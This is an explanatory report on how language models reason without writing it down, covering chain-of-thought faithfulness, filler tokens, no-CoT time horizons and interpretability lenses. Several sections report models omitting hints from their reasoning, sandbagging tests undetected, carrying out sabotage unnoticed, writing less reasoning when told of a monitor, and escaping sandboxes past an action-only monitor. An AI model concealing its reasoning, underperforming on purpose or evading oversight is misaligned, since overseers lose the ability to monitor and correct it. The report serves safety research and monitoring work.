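# Detecting Unverbalised Reasoning in Language Models with Interpretability

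## What unverbalised reasoning is and where it can be read

Unverbalised reasoning is computation that shapes a language model's output but doesn't appear in any text the model writes. Language models are the systems behind assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, and many of them write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read these passages to find out why a model went wrong, and run automated monitors over them to catch signs of intended misbehaviour. Unverbalised reasoning is missing from these passages, but it leaves traces inside the model as numbers that anyone with access to the model's internals can record. Interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, has produced several methods for turning those numbers into something a person can read.

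### From a prompt to the next word

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" as an example. The model completes it with "8". A person would first work out that the animal is a spider, but the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network that handles text as a sequence of tokens: words, word fragments and special characters. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, so that the vector at "is" can take in something from "legs" and "webs". The other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works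 on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the vector at each position as a shared channel, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own result back, so at any depth it equals the original token's vector plus everything the layers have added so far. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update in one line:

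$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at one position after layer $\ell$, and the two $\Delta$ terms are what the attention part and the MLP add. After the last layer, $L$, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by a fixed "unembedding" matrix $W_U$, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

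$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$$

A forward pass is one run from the input tokens to these probabilities. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts the next pass.

In this report, an activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, and each vector contains 4,096 numbers. If every word of the spider prompt is one token, a model of this size computes 352 vectors, or about 1.4 million numbers, to produce one visible token.

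What can be read from an activation depends on its position in the prompt as well as its layer, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The activations at "animal" cannot identify a spider, because "spins webs" comes later. Only the last position has access to the whole prompt. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers could read "spider" from activations in the middle layers with the Jacobian lens, a technique that turns an activation into a ranked list of words.

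### Why a chain of thought is not a record

A model generates a chain of thought the same way it generates any other text. If it writes "the animal is a spider" before giving its answer, it has predicted those tokens one at a time, each from a final-layer vector. No part of the transformer records the intermediate activations and translates them into words. Training does not necessarily make the text describe those activations accurately, either. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, a chain of thought is usually judged by whether the answer is correct, and a model can answer correctly while describing its own processing inaccurately.

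Written explanations also differ in form from the computation they describe. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a transformer computes along many routes at once, while a written explanation is a single sequence that can follow at most one of them. Their example, from research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, is the sum 36 + 59. Internally, the model combined addition features with something like a lookup table ("add something near 36 to something near 60"). When asked how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues concede that most of the evidence for this mismatch comes from smaller models, but they expect it to persist in larger ones.

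Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) observes that a transformer can get a result from a late layer back to an early one only through the tokens it writes. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory. This is the main reason to expect chains of thought to be informative on hard problems. However, it guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, and the paper accepts that the incriminating part could stay in the activations.

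A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it reflects the computation behind the answer. Barez and colleagues require that the steps of a faithful chain matter to the answer, that the answer depend on those steps, and that the chain leave out no critical cause, though it need not mention every internal operation. They also include logical soundness, but not as a strict requirement, since a model may reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

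### Four ways for reasoning to go unwritten

A model may write at length and still omit the consideration that decided its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but analysis of its internals indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing the intermediate value 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

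Researchers disagree about whether an omission of this kind makes the text unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) treats a chain of thought as a compressed account that cannot be expected to list every influence, and classes some omitted hints as incompleteness rather than unfaithfulness. The disagreement is about how much a summary can leave out before it misleads. In the trigonometry case, the text left out the actual reason for the answer, which is hard to excuse as compression. The label matters less for detection, because a reader of the text misses the hint's influence either way.

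A model can also complete reasoning steps within a single forward pass, with no chain of thought, as in the spider example. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found that the model internally represented Texas on the way to "Austin", alongside a more direct association between Dallas and Austin. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues had earlier looked for the same pattern in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the unstated link is Stevie Wonder. According to *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), early layers tend to identify the linking entity and later layers tend to use it. The number of layers therefore limits how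 many dependent steps fit into one pass.

Computation can also spread over tokens whose text has no bearing on the problem. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put rows of dots or counting sequences between a question and the place for its answer. With dots, the accuracy of the open-weight model DeepSeek V3 on small systems of equations rose from 31% to 61%. Information flowed from the question into the dot positions and from there to the answer. The dots give the model more positions to compute in but no more successive layers, because their text is fixed and cannot carry a late-layer result back to the first layer. Consistent with this, the researchers found that the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as without dots, only spread over more positions. In a written chain of thought, by contrast, each value appeared just before the model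 wrote it down.

A gain in accuracy from filler tokens does not alone prove that the model took hidden steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found that on one multiplication task the gain remained even when they stopped the filler positions from attending to the question, so it did not come from work on that particular question. Extra tokens also shift positions and attention patterns, which may account for part of the benefit.

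Finally, some developers build models designed to carry out reasoning steps in vectors, for instance by feeding the last internal state back in as the next input in place of a written token. *Reasoning Beyond Language* (2025) surveys these latent reasoning models. Such models no longer have to put long reasoning into text, and Korbak and colleagues warn that they might not need to verbalise anything.

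Reasoning written in a code is a separate problem. The taxonomy *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* uses "encoded reasoning" for chains of thought that conceal extra meaning in ordinary-looking sentences (steganography) or that drift into private jargon or an invented language. The words in these chains carry the reasoning, so someone with the key could recover it from the transcript alone. A key could not recover reasoning from Brauer and colleagues' dots, because the same dots follow every question. People use "neuralese" both for reasoning in vectors and for strange written languages, but the taxonomy reserves it for reasoning in vectors.

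### Information that is present and information that the model uses

Finding "spider" in an activation shows that the information is there, but not that the model used it to arrive at "8". Researchers call finding information in this way decoding, and they often do it with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a property from activations. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares this to dropping block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could work out the word from the ripples, even though the word plays no role in how the pond behaves.

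To test whether a model uses the information in an activation, researchers change the activation, let the forward pass continue and see what happens to the output. In steering they add a chosen vector, such as one that stands for "ant". In ablation they remove a component, and in patching they replace part of an activation, often with one recorded on a different prompt. In the spider experiment, the researchers replaced the "spider" component with an "ant" component and left the rest of the activation alone. The answer changed from "8" to "6". This is convincing because damaging the model could have produced any wrong answer, but 6 is the answer to expect if later layers use the animal to look up its number of legs. Lindsey and colleagues got a similar result when they replaced the model's representation of Texas with that of California and the model answered "Sacramento".

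Brauer and colleagues tested the dots by patching. They paired questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93 with questions that added the same number to a different recalled fact, then copied the stored internal state at the dot positions from the first question to the second. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of next tokens for the second, and became the output in 13% of pairs. The dot positions therefore influence the answer but seldom determine it on their own.

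In practice, a lens can decode a representation that the model isn't using for its current task. *Verbalizable Representations* describes a test with Spanish passages in which the lens showed "Spanish" at similar rates whatever the task. When the model was asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, replacing that representation with the one for "French" changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the replacement. It must have used the passage's language in both tasks, so the test rules out only a role for that one representation in the continuation.

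In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues tested how far a probe that detects truth and falsehood relies on the same information as the model it reads, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model from Google. They broke activations down into features, directions that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and compared the features the probe weighted most with those that most affected the model's own true-or-false answers. Only about 12% were on both lists. Removing these shared features flipped up to 27% of answers, against 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The difference was smaller on statements not used to rank the features, 12% against 8.5%, so the order of the effects looks more reliable than their relative size. Models can also use information that probes barely detect. In image models that count objects, *Causality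 ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found activations that changed the count when patched, even though probes could recover little from them.

Barez and colleagues note that intervening on one component can alter meanings the experimenter did not intend to change. They also note that when an intervention blocks one route to an answer, another can take over. An ablation with no effect is therefore poor evidence that the model was not using what the researchers removed.

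### Checking a reading without an answer key

For most prompts, nobody knows the correct reading of an activation. Developers choose how a model is trained, but they don't design the internal computation that results. Human annotators can judge whether a sentence is true or rude, but they have no independent way to interpret a vector. Asking the model only produces more text, and the 36 + 59 example shows how much that text can differ from the computation. Researchers therefore rely on three substitutes for ground truth.

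One approach is to choose tasks with known intermediate steps. To add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, a model should reach 74 and 6 before it reaches 80, so Brauer and colleagues could check whether their readings contained those values. But the model may not take the expected steps. Pan and colleagues report work in which performance on multi-step questions fell by nearly a factor of three once researchers excluded direct associations between the question and the answer. If a method finds no intermediate step on such a question, the model may not have used one.

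Another test is to change the prompt in a way that should change the reading. In *Verbalizable Representations*, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied out a sentence about a painting. The lens returned "orange", and sometimes "lemon", midway through the word "crookedly". Without such an instruction, target concepts almost never appeared in tests of this kind. But mentioning a concept could make it appear almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. The test therefore shows that the reading responds to the prompt, but it is weaker evidence that the model was concentrating on anything.

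The last substitute is a model organism, which is a model that researchers train to have a hidden trait so that they can test whether a method finds it. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". The experimenters know what behaviour they trained into the model, but not how the model represents it. A trait trained in on purpose may also be easier to find than one that ordinary training produced by accident.

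## How much models work out without writing it down

Researchers can find signs of unverbalised reasoning using only a model's outputs, so outsiders can test commercial models whose internals they cannot access. If an answer depends on something that the chain of thought leaves out, or if a model solves a hard problem before writing any working, some of the computation must have happened in the activations alone.

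### Hints that go unmentioned

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (April 2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. Some hints were harmless, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. Others implied misconduct, such as an answer that the model had supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. The researchers then selected the cases where adding the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted option. The hint had very probably influenced those answers, so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

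Both models are now old, and the test would be limited even on newer ones, because copying a hinted letter takes so little computation that a model can do it without writing anything down. Emmons and colleagues later tested hints that a model has to work through before it can use them, and found that models then wrote the working in their chain of thought. Dhoot found the same pattern across eleven models, which readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but wrote out their reasoning when a hint required real computation. The 25% and 39% therefore measure how often two models acknowledged a simple hint, not what share of a model's reasoning goes unwritten.

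### Filler tokens

A more demanding test uses filler tokens, such as the rows of dots that Brauer and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3. The idea goes back at least to Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), who showed that transformers could solve two hard algorithmic tasks using dots in place of a chain of thought, but only after dense, specialised training. Greenblatt (2025) found in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that newer models no longer needed that training. Using a count such as "1 2 3" as filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition problems from 45% to 51%, while models released before 2024 did not benefit.

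In July 2026 Baherwani and colleagues extended the test to 13 models, with their reasoning modes switched off. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and a new question. The researchers inserted about 100 filler tokens into the model's reply, using the same filler for every question, and then added the word "Answer:" so that the model had to respond at once. For comparison, they ran the same 1,000 problems with no filler in the examples or the reply.

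The table gives accuracy for six of the models, with the numbers 1 to 100 as filler. The arithmetic problems had five to seven nested operations, and the multiplication problems used four-digit numbers.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
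| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained far more, 30 points on arithmetic, but its interface does not let researchers insert text into a reply, and the result may reflect selection effects. GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve, because it got 99.8% of the arithmetic and 98.5% of the multiplication right with no filler and no written working.

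The gains depended heavily on the choice of filler, so they are hard to interpret as a measure of hidden work. Counting had no effect on Qwen3-235B's multiplication accuracy, but some other sequences improved it. The fillers that hurt accuracy most when the prompt had no solved examples helped most when it had ten. A related model, Qwen3.5-397B, fell to nearly 0% on multiplication when the filler consisted of words such as animal names, because it began writing at length instead of giving a short answer. Filler can evidently change how a model approaches the task as well as give it room to compute.

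Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether filler could help a model follow a rule that its visible output would not explain. They told Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to write "N/A" whenever the true product was odd. With filler, it followed the rule on 44.5% of the odd products, up from 33.5%, and its multiplication was no less accurate on the even ones. Filler gave no significant gain on rules based on division by three or seven. The odd-product rule is easier to check, since a product is odd only when both factors are odd, which their last digits show. On that rule, Qwen3-235B went from 0% to 98.8% with filler, but its multiplication became much worse.

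Attempts to train the ability into Qwen3-235B largely failed. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, made it strongly prefer some fillers over others, but fillers gave it no lasting advantage at test time. In another experiment, the model answered two questions in one reply, with a reasoning passage for each. The reward depended on the second answer, and a monitoring model penalised any work on the second question that appeared in the first passage. Qwen3-235B reached 96.5% accuracy while writing a first passage with no real content. Deleting that passage lowered accuracy to 94.4%, but replacing it with a single random token restored the full score, so the passage had served as a cue and contained no hidden reasoning.

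### Hard problems with no working

Filler adds a few points to a model's unaided score, but unaided scores have also risen quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. Drawing on those tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

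Among other things, AISI measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing down any steps. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of AISI's findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models AISI had tested earlier, the figure was only about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not the time the models took.

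Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explain how researchers can arrive at such an estimate. They gave 14 models questions from 43 benchmarks and used prompts and output formats that prevented any reasoning before the answer. They also needed to know how long each question takes a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. For some benchmarks they had recorded times and for others they ran small trials. For the rest they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate the time, with human timings as examples. They then fitted a logistic curve relating a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time $t$:

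$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \ln t + b)}}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from the fit, and $a$ is negative because longer questions are harder. The "50% time horizon" is the $t$ at which the curve crosses one half, $e^{-b/a}$. A model with a three-minute horizon will fail many shorter questions and solve some longer ones.

GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, had a time horizon of about three minutes. As a check on the human timings, Ward and colleagues also scored each question by the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, needed to solve it. GPT-5.5 reached about 1,500 tokens on that scale. The time horizon had doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days), and would reach about seven minutes by 2028 if the trend continued.

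GPT-6 Astra appeared in September 2026 and had already exceeded that forecast. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes, in line with an earlier AISI estimate of 30 minutes on maths alone. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in several of the benchmarks, which lacked the harder questions needed to show where it starts to fail. The researchers added ten hypothetical sets of longer tasks and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, but a different assumption changes the estimate considerably. Stronger evidence for a real jump comes from tasks made of many dependent steps, such as following a chain of look-ups, where Astra did much better than earlier models.

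How much a horizon of this length matters depends on what a model would use it for. Ward and colleagues think three minutes of human-equivalent reasoning might be enough to decide whether to comply with an instruction or whether a scenario looks like a test, but they doubt it would be enough for long-term planning against the developers. They also stress that they measured what models could work out without writing it down, and some models write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. But reasoning models don't usually answer without writing out their reasoning first, so their true capacity may be higher than the test shows.

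### How training changes what models write

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined which stages of development change how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, affected the ability to reason without a chain of thought, as did some changes to the architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought.

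For pretraining, the relevant measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts a text of $N$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens, so lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reasoned better without a chain of thought. This is plausible, because each prediction comes from one forward pass, and a model that predicts difficult text well must work out more within that pass. The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation and asks all leading developers to publish theirs. However, the correlation can't isolate the cause,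 because models with lower perplexity often differ in size and training data too. Astra's architecture may account for part of its jump, because the model reportedly runs its activations through some layers repeatedly.

The ability to control the chain of thought, such as leaving a consideration out of the written reasoning when told to, is a separate one. In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that leading models were poor at this, which it found reassuring. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra had more control than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to write down incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests undetected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. 凤凰网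 reports that in AISI's tests, recent models were also better than older ones at omitting specified content, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.

All of these results come from models following instructions, and AISI gave no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. OpenAI's earlier *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reached a milder conclusion about reinforcement learning. It measured whether monitors could detect particular behaviours at successive points in two large training runs, and found that monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. The conclusions may differ because a model can gain the ability to censor its reasoning without using it in such tests. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that the early rise depends strongly on the training data, especially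 its diversity.

OpenAI calls its two November measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but it expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable.

### Why chains of thought remain useful

The same 2025 study contains some of the best evidence that written reasoning is informative. OpenAI built 13 evaluations covering behaviours such as flattering users, cheating on coding tasks and relying on hints. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. Longer chains were generally easier to monitor. However, monitors did very badly on one test of whether a model was reasoning about pleasing the user.

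The study also suggests ways to get more of the reasoning into text. A smaller model that reasons at length can come close to a larger model that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power. Follow-up questions also helped. When the researchers asked a model afterwards whether it had used a hint, it revealed more in its new chain of thought than in its new answer. The models in these experiments, such as o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, are much weaker than Astra at reasoning without text, so the size of the benefit may be different for Astra.

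Models depend most on writing in long tasks. Ward and colleagues compare their trend, measured without a chain of thought, with one for software tasks on which models could reason in text. The time horizon on the software tasks doubled every 182 days, about twice as fast. They attribute most of the progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking sentences, and concluded that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

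A monitoring model normally reviews both an agent's actions and the text it uses to plan them, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In a test by AISI, the monitor saw only the actions while models tried to escape a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to make an attempt, even though the version tested had its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated sequences of actions. 凤凰网's account suggests that AISI did not compare this monitor with one that read the reasoning, so the test doesn't show how many more escapes reading the text would have exposed.

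Models may also write less reasoning when they are told that it is monitored. The same news account describes an OpenAI test in which agents wrote noticeably less after researchers told them about a monitor. AISI still considers monitoring useful when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

### What outputs cannot reveal

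Some researchers have tried to detect unwritten reasoning from finer details of behaviour than accuracy. Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, compared how two small Qwen models responded to a neutral prompt, a request to reason step by step and a request to answer directly. They combined six measurements, including how uncertain the model was about each token and whether it gave the same answer to a reworded question. Their score is the difference between two distances:

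$$\text{score} = D(\text{neutral}, \text{direct answer}) - D(\text{neutral}, \text{step by step})$$

A positive score means the model's behaviour under the neutral prompt was closer to its behaviour when reasoning. Both models scored well above zero on school maths problems. But the first version of the score was also high for single-step sums and simple factual questions, which need no chain of reasoning. Longer replies had shifted the measurements, and most of these false signals disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length.

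Even with the adjusted score, part of the resemblance may come from reasoning that the model did write. On a second set of questions, one of the models wrote a median of 254 tokens under the neutral prompt, compared with 372 when asked to reason and 6 when asked to answer directly. Singh and colleagues accept that their score is neither an observation nor proof of a hidden reasoning trace.

Accuracy has a similar limitation, because a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. When Astra solves a 40-minute problem at once, it may have followed the student's method, found a shortcut or remembered a similar problem. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test recall as well as reasoning. The 40 minutes is how long a person would take, and the model's method may have little in common with a person's. Outputs also don't show what else a model was considering.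 Baherwani and colleagues could measure how often Claude Opus 4.5 followed the odd-number rule because they had written the rule themselves. Someone who saw only the questions and answers would first have had to guess that there was a rule.

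## Reading internal states as words: the logit lens and the Jacobian lens

Every transformer ends with an unembedding step, which converts the last layer's output vector into a score, called a logit, for each token. In 2020, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggested applying this step to activations from earlier layers, a method that became known as the logit lens.

### The logit lens

To read an activation $h_\ell$ from layer $\ell$, researchers normalise it as the model would normalise its final activation, multiply it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, and sort the tokens by score:

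$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

The top token is what the model would predict next if the remaining layers added nothing to the residual stream. Repeating the calculation at each layer shows how the prediction develops.

*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, applies the logit lens to Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". From layer 15 the top tokens include "been", "not" and "a", which are possible next words but do not identify the animal. The lens recovers the unstated animal only in the last quarter of the model, where "spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29.

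The logit lens works in late layers because each layer adds to the residual stream without replacing it, so a late activation is already similar to the final one. Earlier activations can represent the same concept in a different direction, which later layers convert into the direction that the unembedding matrix $W_U$ matches to the word. Applying $W_U$ before that conversion gives the wrong word or a meaningless fragment. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify the planet Mars, which the prompt didn't name, to answer "red". In the first half of the model, the logit lens returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

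An earlier remedy, the tuned lens, learns a separate correction for each layer. It is trained to match the model's final prediction, so it is poor at showing intermediate steps. On the Mars prompt, it gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards, and "Mars" appeared only lower in its lists.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a different correction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is based on what activations do to later outputs. Suppose that a researcher slightly changes one number in an activation. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final residual stream at that position and at later ones. For a small enough change, the shift is proportional to it, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian gives the proportions.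 The J-lens uses an average of these matrices:

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; i \le j}{\text{average}}\;\frac{\partial h_L^{(j)}}{\partial h_\ell^{(i)}}$$

Here $i$ is the position of the change, $j$ is the same position or a later one, and $L$ is the last layer. The average runs over both positions and over a thousand prompts. Each prompt is 128 tokens of text similar to the model's pretraining data. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ before the usual final step:

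$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves the vector unchanged.

A model with two-dimensional activations and a two-word vocabulary shows the difference. Let the output vectors be dog = (1, 0) and cat = (0, 1), and let the activation be $h$ = (1, 0). Suppose that the later layers always rotate activations anticlockwise by 90 degrees. Then

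$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jh = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The logit lens compares $h$ with the output vectors. It scores "dog" 1 and "cat" 0, so it reads "dog". The J-lens compares $Jh$ with the output vectors and reads "cat", the word the model will produce.

The averaging matters because real layers treat the same activation differently on different prompts. In the spider prompt, the "spider" activation pushes the model towards "8", so a Jacobian from that prompt alone would link the activation to the number. Most other texts about spiders don't ask about legs, but in many of them the same activation makes the word "spider" more likely later. Averaging keeps this general tendency and dilutes the effect specific to one prompt. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on the paper, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache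 consider averaging the central idea of the method. They think it separates what a model is ready to report from what merely affects its output in one context.

A J-lens reading is therefore a list of words that an activation tends to make the model output, now or later. It is not a forecast of the next word, and Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens predicted the next token worse than the logit lens or the tuned lens. On the Gemma prompt, "spiders" appeared in the J-lens list at layer 21 and ranked first from layers 22 to 24, several layers before the animal appeared in the logit lens.

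Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, and the J-lens recovered the most concepts on every set. It was only slightly better than the logit lens on two-step factual questions, but much better on, for example, multilingual prompts and sums with several operations. On the two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens direction. A J-lens averaged over only ten prompts still beat the other two lenses.

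### The J-space

The matrix $W_U J_\ell$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and these rows are the J-lens vectors. In the two-word example, the J-lens vector for "cat" is (1, 0), the same as the activation that leads to "cat". A real vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so researchers could write almost any activation as a mixture of J-lens vectors in many different ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors and no negative amounts:

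$$h_\ell \approx a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_k v_k, \qquad a_i \geq 0$$

The J-space is the set of activations that such a mixture can reproduce exactly, with $k$ usually no more than 25. For any other activation, the nearest point in this set is its J-space component, and the rest of the activation lies outside the J-space. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, uses "J-space" for the range of layers where the lens works best, but Gurnee and colleagues define it at every layer.

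The choice of 25 vectors came from adding J-lens vectors to the mixture until another one improved it less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the median stopping point was about 25. Together, these vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what the same number of random directions explained. Measured by variance, the method therefore misses at least nine tenths of what the activations contain.

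Dehaene and Naccache suspect that the number of separate ideas is lower than 25, because several tokens may describe one object or scene. A test with lists of words supports this. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 had read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them ranked among the top 25 J-lens tokens in at least one middle layer, and only one or two did so in any single layer. When the list consisted of 80 animals, nearly all of them ranked in the top 25 after the model had read only a few, including those it had not yet read. The tokens seem to have stood for the whole category.

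### Swapping the intermediate step

J-lens vectors are computed from measured effects on a model's output, so we would expect some connection with what the model says. It is less obvious that the model would also use them for steps it never writes down. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by exchanging one concept for another inside the activation. For example, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

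For a source concept with vector $v_s$ and a target concept with vector $v_t$, let $V$ be the matrix with these two vectors as columns. The researchers calculate how much of each vector the activation contains, $c = V^{\dagger}h$, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. They then exchange the two amounts:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

The function $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. If an activation contains 0.9 of "spider" and 0.1 of "ant", the patched activation contains 0.1 of "spider" and 0.9 of "ant". The part of the activation at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

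On 50 two-step factual questions, swapping the concept changed the model's top answer to the correct answer for the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The concept swap took effect earlier than a swap of the answer itself, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that later layers still had to compute the answer from the concept. If the "ant" vector already contained some "6", so that the concept swap inserted the answer directly, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

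The same technique worked on other kinds of hidden step. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 finished the couplet with "coming fight", and the J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the model wrote "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also affected the word before it. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered with the Chinese word for "big", while the J-lens showed the English word "big" in the middle layers. Swapping this word for "long" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens on Opus 4.5 showed 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top of the list in that order. Separate patching experiments showed that the values mattered at the same depths.

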